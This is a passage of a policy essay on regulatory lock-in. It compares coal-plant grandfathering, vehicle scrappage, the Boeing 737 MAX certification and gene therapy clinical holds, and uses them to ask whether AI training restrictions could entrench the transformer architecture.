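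Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 version of the paper estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the dollar figures are much less reliable than the finding about retirement.

These estimates compare the actual law with one that covered every boiler. They are a good argument for including old plants, but they don't show that the air would have been cleaner with no law at all. Stavins thinks such rules leave the environment worse off than no regulation only in limited cases. A critic of AI restrictions who cites New Source Review therefore needs to say whether the proposed alternative is broader restrictions or none.

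It is also an imperfect example of a locked-in design. Many of the new plants were coal boilers too, so what persisted was mostly old equipment. A closer parallel is combined heat and power, in which a gas turbine generates electricity and its waste heat warms buildings or drives an industrial process. According to Stavins, Byron Swift found that New Source Review discouraged these plants by requiring exhaust controls on turbines that were already clean. Removing the little pollution that remained cost more than $25,000 a ton, 25 to 75 times as much as cuts at existing sources. As in reactor licensing, the rules required equipment that made little sense for a different technology.

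The old coal plants eventually lost their advantage, but it took about three decades for natural gas to become cheap enough to outweigh the exemption. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, attribute nearly all coal plant retirements between 2005 and 2015 to natural gas prices and electricity consumption.

### The Gruenspecht effect

In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that the same thing could happen with cars. An owner scraps a car when a repair costs more than it would add to the car's value. Suppose an old car needs a $700 repair, would be worth $800 afterwards and would fetch $150 as scrap. The repair adds only $650, so the owner scraps the car. If stricter standards make new cars more expensive, some buyers will look for used ones instead, which could raise the repaired car's value to $900. The repair would then add $750,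 so the owner would keep the older, more polluting car on the road.

Gruenspecht applied this to the American standards of 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Stavins reports the estimates:

- Sales of new cars would be 2 to 5 percent lower over the first five years.
- Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher.
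- Nitrogen oxide emissions would be lower throughout.
- By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent below its level without the standards, and hydrocarbons 15 percent below.

The later figures were projections, since the standards were only about a year old. They suggest a small perverse effect that ended within about six years as the old cars wore out. In 2001, Gruenspecht found a worse case when he analysed a California requirement that manufacturers include zero-emission cars in their 1998 sales. Manufacturers would have raised the price of other cars to cover the cost, and sales would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The extra pollution from old cars would have outweighed the benefit of the clean ones. California dropped the 1998 requirement.

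In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem calculated that 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from stricter fuel-economy standards would be lost because people would keep old cars longer. To measure how scrapping responds to used-car prices, they used changes in petrol prices, which affect the value of cars with high and low fuel use differently. When the value of one kind of used car rose by 1 percent, owners scrapped about 0.7 percent fewer of that kind.

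*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) examined half a century of exhaust standards. Pollution per mile from new American cars has fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s, mostly because of the standards. But the standards did nothing to encourage people to scrap older cars, which produce most of the remaining pollution. Although the rules favoured old cars, they still made new ones much cleaner, because people kept buying new cars.

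### How a new aircraft can keep an old certificate

An exempt boiler or car eventually wears out, but an aircraft manufacturer can keep building new copies of an old design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that later changes the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one.

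The FAA tightened its rules for changes to approved aircraft designs in 2000 because, according to the Department of Transportation, manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones. Under the Changed Product Rule, the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the change affects, must normally meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. Exceptions apply if the change is not significant, if it leaves an area unaffected, or if meeting the latest standard would add little safety or be impractical. A "substantial" change requires the whole aircraft to meet current standards.

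The FAA certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth model derived from it, in March 2017. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous generation. The FAA decided that the MAX was a significant change but never seriously considered requiring a new certificate. Its guidance on what counted as a substantial change focused on large structural changes and left out changes to software or to the pilots' role.

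The 737 MAX's approval combined standards dating from 1967 to 2012, with exceptions to about 40 regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an investigation by NASA and ten aviation authorities, found that the basic arrangement of the 737's flight computers had hardly changed in 50 years. Some newer safety concepts were left out because the FAA and Boeing had judged them impractical for such an old design.

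### What went wrong with the MAX

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

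The certification rules contributed to the 737 MAX crashes in at least two ways. The sensor officially counted as neither changed nor affected, because it was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not alter it. But a faulty reading could now move the aircraft's tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine areas "affecting a change", which would have drawn attention to this connection.

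The other contribution concerns warnings to the crew. Since 1982, most newly certified airliners had used a central system that helps pilots deal with several alarms at once. Boeing acknowledged in a June 2012 presentation that the 737's alerts would not meet the latest regulation. It obtained an exception, arguing that a new system would make the MAX less like other 737s and greatly affect pilot training. Pilots in both accidents had to make sense of several alarms at once, so a modern system might have helped, but nobody can say whether it would have saved either aircraft.

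Commercial pressure is a better explanation than easier certification for why Boeing kept the 737 at all. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft when, in December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that it said would cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. A few months later, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. One industry analyst estimated at the time that a new design would cost Boeing about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Easier certification must account for some of that gap, but keeping the 737 would have saved Boeing a great deal on design and factories under any rules.

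Airbus had also put new engines on a 1980s design, the A320, and got the new version approved under an amended certificate. The A320 stood higher off the ground than the 737 and had more modern flight controls, and its new version had no comparable crashes. Amending an old certificate was therefore not enough on its own to cause the 737 MAX accidents.

The FAA also did not fully understand what it was approving. Boeing had designed MCAS for a narrow range of high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that the international investigators found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. They also cited "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults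 FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The House staff were harsher, describing a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

Poor disclosure and weak oversight could have been just as dangerous in a completely new aircraft. The rule itself only made the old design cheaper to extend and let Boeing and the FAA review the changes piece by piece. The investigators found that both had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied, which suggests that better compliance with those rules would not have been enough.

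### The value of a known record

There is a good safety argument for building on an old design, because years of service reveal faults that testing missed, and pilots and mechanics learn how the aircraft behaves. When the investigators reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and many of those aircraft were updated versions of old designs. New designs also bring new faults. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013, little more than a year after it entered service, following two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries.

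But an accident record is good evidence only about parts that still work together in the same way. The sensor had been acceptable on earlier 737s, but its long record there could not show what would happen once MCAS depended on it. The same is true of any old system that gains new capabilities through software.

The MAX also returned to service without a new basic design. The first two problems listed in the FAA (2021) review were the software's reliance on one sensor and its repeated nose-down commands. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they detect a high angle. As with American reactors after Three Mile Island, engineers could fix a specific fault in an old design once they knew about it. Boeing never built a completely new aircraft instead of the MAX, so it is unknown whether one would have been safer.

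### Removing the advantage of age

In all three cases, people face easier rules if they keep something old than if they replace it. The same could happen under AI laws that treat old and new models differently. The exemption does the most harm when the old design stays useful for a long time and the replacement would have been much better.

One remedy is to apply the same standard to old and new plants. In 1990, Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and required all owners to hold a tradable permit for each ton. Over time, many owners of previously exempt boilers switched to cleaner coal or installed scrubbers. Existing plants received some permits free, which resembles grandfathering, but Bialek and colleagues point out that owners kept receiving them even after closing a plant, so the free permits gave them no reason to keep it open. Legislators who need to compensate owners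 could do the same, so that compensation doesn't depend on continued use.

Payments for scrapping old machines work in a similar way. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 bounty on 15-year-old cars would have cut pollution more than the new-car standards did. Jacobsen and colleagues favour higher registration fees on dirty cars, which would encourage owners to scrap them without being paid to, though they warn that the effects on inequality are complicated.

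Governments can also require owners to upgrade old equipment, but a new government can repeal the requirement. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency set greenhouse gas limits for existing coal plants and new gas plants. It repealed most of those rules in September 2026. EPA (2026) objected that the rules relied on technology that was not available quickly or widely enough, and that they would have forced many plants to close early rather than upgrade.

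Expiry dates have proved hard to keep too. New Source Review had no fixed expiry date, only the expectation that plants would soon be too old to keep running. After the MAX crashes, a December 2020 law required the FAA to reconsider how it amends type certificates, including whether they should have a time limit. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), which advises the FAA on this, was still working on definitions and examples in July 2026.

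The 2020 law did set one firm deadline by barring the FAA, after two years, from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so in December 2022 Congress let them keep the old system. In return, it required Boeing to provide extra safeguards against false sensor readings for those versions and for MAXs already in service.

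Regulators can instead narrow the gap by making new designs easier to approve. In June 2026, the FAA proposed updating its standards for large aircraft so that manufacturers need fewer exemptions and special conditions. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) predicts lower costs with no loss of safety. However, the savings would apply to changed aircraft as well as new ones, so the proposal may do little to affect a choice like the one Boeing faced in 2011.

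## Gene therapy after its early deaths and cancers

Old boilers and airliner designs survived partly because the rules were less strict for them than for their replacements. In gene therapy, regulators restricted the designs that had harmed patients, and over the next two decades researchers largely moved to other designs.

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. The gene usually travels in a vector, a virus that researchers have modified to carry it into cells without multiplying there. Choosing a vector is the field's main design decision, because it affects which cells receive the gene, how long the gene keeps working and what can go wrong.

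### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused a vector made from an adenovirus into the artery that supplies the liver. He died four days later. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, the vector had spread from his liver to the rest of his body and set off a massive immune reaction, probably in part because of the proteins in its shell.

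The trial was designed to find a safe dose, and Gelsinger was its 18th participant. An earlier participant had received the same dose without life-threatening effects. Some monkeys had died after receiving the vector at about 15 times Gelsinger's dose. The researchers later concluded that animal studies were a limited guide to human reactions, that people's reactions varied widely, and that the danger rose steeply with the dose.

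The team had also broken the rules by not pausing the trial after earlier participants developed serious liver problems, and by treating Gelsinger even though his liver was working too poorly for him to qualify. In January 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all eight trials at the university's gene therapy institute, according to The Scientist's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*.

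The FDA did not halt all trials of adenoviral vectors. About a quarter of the 372 gene therapy trials registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used them, and an NIH committee recommended that this work continue with greater caution. The government mostly demanded more information. The federal health department announced that researchers would have to submit their plans for monitoring trials, and that experts would meet regularly to share safety data (HHS, 2000). After officials reminded researchers that they had to report serious harms, the NIH received nearly 700 reports, including some of deaths before Gelsinger's.

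Adenoviral vectors lost favour for inherited liver diseases, though some researchers kept improving them. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes how removing all the viral genes made these vectors less toxic and left room for more DNA. Many other researchers turned to the adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease. AAV vectors carry none of the virus's own genes and usually provoke a weaker immune reaction than adenoviral vectors, but they hold much less DNA.

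### The leukaemias

The second failure involved retroviruses, which insert their genes into a cell's chromosomes. This is useful in blood stem cells, because the new gene is copied each time the cell divides. A gene that stays outside the chromosomes, as it usually does with AAV, gets lost as the cells multiply.

In 1999, doctors in Paris began a gene therapy trial for boys with X-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves them with almost no working immune system and usually kills them in their first year if untreated. A similar trial in London soon followed. Doctors took stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a retroviral vector to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. Most of the 20 boys gained a much better immune system, but *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, a 2026 review, reports that six developed leukaemia 2 to 14 years later and that 18 of the 20 were still alive.

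The vector contained a strong viral enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases gene activity. In some cells the vector had inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer, and the enhancer switched that gene on. Researchers had discussed this danger for years, but their animal tests were too weak to detect it, according to *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*.

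Regulators responded with clinical holds. A hold stops a trial from enrolling new patients, as BioWorld explains, so it pauses one use of a technology. After the first leukaemia in 2002, the FDA halted three American trials. Germany's regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), told doctors to stop treating patients with retrovirally modified cells until it had made further decisions.

A second French boy then fell ill, and in January 2003 the FDA extended its hold to every trial that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. The hold covered 30 trials, about 15 percent of the gene therapy trials under way. Another 30 trials used retroviruses in other cell types and could continue.

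At the end of February, the FDA's advisers recommended that 27 distantly related trials resume if patients knew about the risk and doctors monitored them for leukaemia, according to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*. The X-SCID trials would accept only patients who had run out of other options. The FDA eased the hold in April, about three months after imposing it, as *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* records.

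### A redesigned vector

Researchers knew how the vector had caused the leukaemias, so they knew which part to change. A self-inactivating vector loses the strong enhancer at its ends before it inserts itself, and a separate switch inside the vector controls the new gene. The vector still enters the chromosomes at unpredictable places, but it should be less likely to activate nearby genes. Researchers showed that a version for X-SCID worked in mice and then tried it in patients, according to *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies*.

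Doctors in France, Britain and the United States tested this vector from about 2010. Like the earlier X-SCID trials, theirs gave no chemotherapy before the treatment, which makes the two vectors easier to compare. *Gene therapy for PIDs* lists preliminary results for eight boys, whose immune cells were recovering. The full results, published in 2014, covered nine:

| | Original vectors | Self-inactivating vector |
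|---|---|---|
| Boys treated | 20 | 9 |
| Time covered | More than 14 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Leukaemias | 6 | 0 |
| Deaths | 2 | 1, from an infection |

Seven of the eight survivors in the new trial recovered working T cells, the immune cells they had lacked, about as quickly as boys in the earlier trials. The evidence on cancer was weaker because some of the original leukaemias appeared only after many years, so the new trial could easily have missed later cases. Even with equal follow-up, if the new vector carried the original risk of 6 in 20, there would be about a 4 percent chance that none of the nine boys developed leukaemia. More reassuringly, the new vector had inserted itself less often near the genes involved in the leukaemias.

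The older kind of vector remained in use. *Gene therapy for PIDs* also lists 40 patients who received retroviral vectors for a related immune disease, ADA-SCID, without a serious adverse event. European regulators approved one such treatment, Strimvelis, in 2016. One of its patients later developed leukaemia, so the older design was not entirely safe for this disease either.

### Did the holds cause the change?

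The deaths and cancers probably did more than the holds to change which vectors researchers used. Researchers moved away from adenoviral vectors for liver disease even though the FDA had closed trials at only one institute and left most other trials running. The broad hold on retroviral vector trials lasted about three months, while the new X-SCID vector took about eight years to reach patients. A researcher who only wanted to avoid the hold could have waited for it to end and used the old vector again.

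Some of the redesign had also begun before anyone was hurt. Gelsinger's vector was meant to be safer than earlier versions, and the government's first safety meeting after his death discussed adenoviral vectors that scientists had already altered much more extensively. Researchers had described self-inactivating retroviral vectors in 1986, but they had a much stronger reason to use them after the leukaemias.

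But the failures might have taught researchers less without regulators. The Pennsylvania team had not paused its trial when its own plan required it to, and the large number of late reports suggests that many other teams had been withholding bad news. Regulators made them share it. The holds also showed that a team could lose its trial by repeating a known mistake. Nobody can neatly separate the effects of the holds from those of the harms, because each hold came soon after the harm that prompted it, and both gave researchers a reason to change.

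If the holds had little to do with the choice of new vectors, they are weak evidence that restrictions improve a technology. They are better evidence against the lock-in argument that stopping trials leaves researchers with the old design, because researchers still moved to new vectors after the holds stopped trials.

### The cost in delay

Both failures slowed the field, according to the review *Gene therapy*. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died. Most of that delay can't be blamed on the holds, since an NIH review found "shortcomings in all current gene transfer vectors" in 1995, before the government had halted anything.

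For boys with X-SCID, though, even a short delay could matter. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* (Blanco, Izotova and colleagues, 2020) reports survival above 90 percent after a stem cell transplant from a matched sibling, but boys without such a donor often did worse. The original gene therapy had kept 18 of 20 boys alive despite the leukaemias. A complete ban until a safer vector was ready would probably have led to some deaths, which is a good reason for the exception the advisers recommended for patients with no other option.

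### Harm from the newer vectors

The newer vectors also had faults. By 2024, 7 of the 67 boys in trials of Skysona, a treatment for an inherited brain disease, had developed blood cancer. Skysona uses a self-inactivating vector based on a lentivirus, another type of retrovirus. Designers had removed the strong enhancers from the vector's ends, but the switch they put inside it comes from a mouse retrovirus and is also powerful, which brought back some of the danger.

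AAV has caused deaths at high doses. Four boys in a trial for a rare muscle disease died in 2020 and 2021 after developing severe liver problems. In 2025, two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved treatment.

In September 2025, a girl under four died about 65 hours after receiving an AAV vector with a shell that the company Capsida had altered to carry it into the brain. According to Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), she was the first patient to receive it, and her dose was about half the highest tested in animals. Investigators found damage to the lining of her blood vessels and swelling in her brain. The original monkey study had found nothing similar. When researchers repeated it with a higher dose and examined the brains after only three days, they saw local swelling, and one monkey died. Capsida closed the trial and another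 that had planned to use the same shell.

AAV can also cause cancer, because a little of its DNA does enter the chromosomes. In 2001, researchers first saw tumours in mice after AAV gene therapy. In May 2026, doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia described the first human tumour with molecular evidence of the same process. It was in the brain of a boy treated four years earlier for Hurler syndrome, an inherited disease that can cause severe brain damage. Surgeons removed the tumour, and his mental development remained ahead of his age.

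The FDA had put that treatment, RGX-111, and a related one, RGX-121, on hold in January, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*. At that point, doctors knew of no tumours in the 32 patients who had received RGX-121, Clinical Trials Arena reported. In August, scans found masses on the spines of five RGX-121 patients, and the FDA imposed another hold. The company described the masses as likely benign, and none of the five had symptoms, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026).

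Then in November, Novartis disclosed nine tumours in patients who had received Zolgensma, its AAV treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In two of the tumours, the vector's switch had landed in or beside a gene that can cause cancer. Cathomen (2026) cautions in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma* that nine tumours among more than 6,000 patients don't give a reliable estimate of the risk, because some may have had other causes and doctors have followed patients for different lengths of time. The reported rate so far is fewer than one tumour per 600 patients, far below the six leukaemias among 20 boys. But Zolgensma has been on the market only since 2019, and one of those leukaemias took 14 years to appear.

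Newer vectors probably made gene therapy safer, but by less than their early results suggested. Each new vector had its own way of failing, and some failures appeared only after doctors had treated many patients or waited several years.

### Why the early vectors did not lock in

Laboratory research stayed legal throughout. After the FDA closed its trials, the Pennsylvania institute gave up human studies but continued to experiment on animals. Its director, James Wilson, later accepted a five-year ban on sponsoring trials. In a statement reproduced in Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), Wilson said he had spent the previous few years on "the discovery and design of new gene transfer vectors". His laboratory found AAV9, the type of AAV that Zolgensma uses. Banning vector research as well as the trials might have prevented or delayed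 the development of one of the main replacements.

The holds were also narrow. In 2000 the FDA stopped the trials at one institute, and in 2003 it halted trials of one class of vector in one kind of cell. Researchers could still learn about other vectors by testing them in patients while the suspect design was on hold.

Finally, few people depended on the early vectors. By February 2000, just over 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy trials, and 89 percent of the registered trials were early tests of safety. Without a large installed base, the early vectors gained little from the increasing returns that helped light-water reactors, and a hospital could switch to AAV without scrapping a major investment or retraining a large workforce.

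This is less true of AAV today. It has approved products, factories and thousands of patients, and the FDA has been more lenient with its established uses than with its experimental ones. The FDA put the experimental treatment RGX-121 on hold over masses that were probably benign. It kept Zolgensma on the market after two tumours with strong evidence of a link to the vector, because it judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026). That judgment is reasonable for a treatment that saves children's lives, but it also means that a safer vector for the same disease may now have to get through trials that the FDA can halt, while the older one remains on sale.

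## How firmly AI is tied to its present architecture

Researchers could drop the early gene therapy vectors easily because few people depended on them. Far more is built around the transformer, including chips, software and many businesses, so it may already be locked in, even without restrictions. In that case, a pause could hardly make the lock-in worse. But if developers can still replace the transformer, a pause might stop them from doing so.

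### What a transformer does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer does this in six steps:

1. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. From each vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents the information it offers, and the value carries that information.
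3. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point. Each comparison gives a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It mixes the values in proportion to the weights and uses the result to update the token's vector. Steps 2 to 4 are known as attention.
5. A small network processes each vector separately. The next layer then repeats steps 2 to 5 with its own settings.
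6. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", "it" might score 3 against "dog" and 1 against "ball". If we ignore the other words, the weight on "dog" is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for "ball". The updated vector for "it" therefore contains mostly information about the dog.

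Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding the numbers in large tables. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for computer graphics, can do many of these operations at once. Earlier language models often processed text one token at a time, and because each step had to wait for the one before, most of a GPU sat idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a text together during training.

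Attention takes a lot of memory when the text is long, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Qwen3-32B, a transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each of its 64 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each key or value. That is 64 × 16 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens need 244 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte).

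### The hardware lottery

Because the transformer fits GPUs so well, it is unclear whether it won on merit. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three more decades to accept deep (many-layered) networks. Ordinary processors were bad at matrix multiplication, and attempts to build special chips for neural networks failed because the chips had too few customers. Software was also a problem, because the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach based on logical rules.

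Neural networks became practical thanks to chips developed for the graphics market. In the 2000s, researchers found that these chips, called GPUs, could train neural networks. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

GPUs and later AI chips then made it harder to use designs that rely on operations other than matrix multiplication. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard about capsule networks, an image-recognition architecture intended to handle rotated objects better. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication.

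No law held neural networks back, so a promising design can go unused for decades without any restriction. But neural networks were eventually widely adopted, so they are an example of long delay, not permanent lock-in. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may have been a worse design.

### What holds the transformer in place

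Chips are the most obvious source of entrenchment. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A designer who starts today must therefore predict which calculations AI will need five or six years from now, and the safest guess is the ones current models use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could cause the industry to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

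AI companies have begun to order custom chips. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled one for inference, which means running a trained model (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts Broadcom-designed, TSMC-built inference chip as model makers diversify silicon*). The more closely a company fits its chips to its present models, the more it will cost to change the models' design.

The start-up Etched planned to go further by making chips specifically for the transformer. According to its investor Kleiner Perkins, the founders began in 2022 with a bet that the transformer would become dominant and that such chips would run it more efficiently. These chips could contribute strongly to lock-in, since a change of architecture might make them worthless. But the company later widened its aim to inference in general. Etched (2026) announced its first working chip in June, with more than $1 billion in customer contracts,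 and reported that its systems were running Mamba, a rival to the transformer, as well as transformers such as Llama.

It is unclear how well the chip runs Mamba. Converge Digest still describes it as specific to transformers, and eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* says Etched had released no independent benchmarks. Even so, Etched had staked its business on the transformer and decided to support an alternative as well.

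Trained models are a second investment that a new architecture could make obsolete, but developers can partly convert them. *Priming* (2026) describes building new designs from already trained transformers. In *Stuck on "A* (2026), researchers replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small transformer, which damaged the model, and they had to repair it.

Chen and colleagues give results for a larger conversion, in which researchers replaced some or all of the attention layers in Llama-3-8B, a transformer from Meta, with Mamba layers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original model scored about 68 percent, the version that kept half of its attention layers scored 56 percent, and the version that kept none scored 45 percent. However, the half-converted model beat the original on a test of following instructions. Conversion can save part of the investment, but a developer who wants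 the best results may still have to train a new model from scratch.

Skills and customers' systems seem to tie the industry less closely to the transformer. The typists who kept QWERTY in use had memorised one layout, whereas much of AI engineers' skill lies in preparing data, running thousands of chips together and testing the results, which they would also need for another type of neural network. They have certainly learned tricks that work only for transformers as well. Most customers send text to a model and get text back, so they usually have no reason to care how its layers work, though they may have adjusted their instructions to suit a particular model.

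### Where the alternatives stand

The best-developed alternatives to the transformer change how a model stores earlier text. A transformer stores something for every token, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token. Linear attention, a closely related method, also uses a fixed-size memory. This takes up much less room, but it may lose details the model later needs.

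Chen and colleagues measured this weakness in very small models. They gave a model with a 64-number memory a list of 128 facts and asked for one of them. It was wrong 99.4 percent of the time. When they added a single attention layer and trained for long enough, the errors almost disappeared. The extra layer also gave the model more memory, and the comparison wasn't meant to be equal.

Developers have therefore mostly built hybrids, which use full attention in some layers and a cheaper method in the others. Full attention lets the model look up exact details, and the cheaper layers keep the cost down. Chen and colleagues collected memory needs and scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds information in long texts:

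| Model | Type | Memory for a million tokens | RULER score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Transformer | 244 GiB | 93.7 |
| MiniMax-01 | Hybrid | 38 GiB | 94.7 |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | Hybrid | 34 GiB | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Hybrid | 23 GiB | 91.8 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Hybrid | 7 GiB | 84.3 |
| xLSTM-7B | Fixed-size memory only | Does not grow with the text | About 20 |

The developers tested at different text lengths, and the models differ in size and training, so small differences in the scores mean little. The differences in memory use are much larger. Qwen3-Next-80B needs less than a tenth as much memory for keys and values as Qwen3-32B, because it stores them in 12 layers instead of 64 and stores half as many numbers in each layer.

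Comparisons that hold the training data constant also favour hybrids, though only at modest sizes. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) reports that a hybrid with 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 40.9 percent on a set of language tests, against 39.3 percent for a transformer. Chen and colleagues cite a study at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid matched or beat both a transformer and a pure state-space model.

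Companies now release many hybrid models. Chen and colleagues examined 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026 and classed 61 as hybrids, including models from Nvidia, IBM and Tencent. In the typical hybrid, about one layer in six used full attention. The count somewhat overstates the change, because some of these models, such as Command A, only combine full attention with attention limited to nearby tokens, which is a smaller departure from the transformer. It also measures how many designs companies released, not how many people used each one.

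The most important case, Kimi K3, came after the count ended. The Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) and linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. According to Chen and colleagues, it was the largest model yet whose weights anyone could download. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 hybrids keep full attention in a quarter of their layers. How far Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have moved away from full attention is less clear, because they do not publish the full designs of their leading models.

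Diffusion language models differ more radically in how they write. They start with blank or scrambled text and revise many tokens at once over several rounds, whereas an ordinary model adds one token at a time. Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. *Beyond Moore's Law* names text diffusion as an approach that lacks efficient hardware. But many diffusion models use a transformer to make each revision, so they need much the same calculations as existing models, and their success would not necessarily displace the transformer.

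The transformer therefore looks less entrenched than light-water reactors were in the 1960s. Within a few years, several companies have replaced most of the attention layers in their models without waiting for new chips. But all of these hybrids kept some full attention, as well as the transformer's general plan of stacked layers that alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token individually. Whether these changes make the architecture any safer is a separate question.

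### Replacing a model and replacing a reactor

A reactor keeps the same coolant and moderator for as long as it runs, often for decades. Oyster Creek, the plant that General Electric sold at a loss in 1963, ran from 1969 to 2018. American reactors are first licensed for 40 years, and regulators have extended many of those licences to 60 years or more.

Developers replace AI models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. A developer that replaced its main model every two years would have about 24 chances to change the architecture over a period as long as Oyster Creek's working life.

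Trying a new AI architecture also costs a small fraction of what a nuclear power plant does. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need roughly 700,000 hours for that. At $5 an hour, renting the chip would cost about $3.5 million, and developers can spread the work over thousands of chips to finish within weeks. This figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the most capable models cost far more.

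A developer can also try a design at a small scale first. Moonshot tested Kimi K3's pattern of layers in a model with 48 billion parameters before using it in K3, which is 58 times larger. Small trials may not reveal every problem that appears at full size, as the reactor industry learned, but they make it more likely that a good design will get a second chance.

However, many proposed restrictions would weaken the comparison with reactors. AI developers can change architectures quickly because they are always training new models, and these restrictions would limit that training. Scher and colleagues, for example, want to halt large training runs while letting people keep using current AI. Until the halt ended, developers might keep in service a model that they would otherwise have retired after two years.

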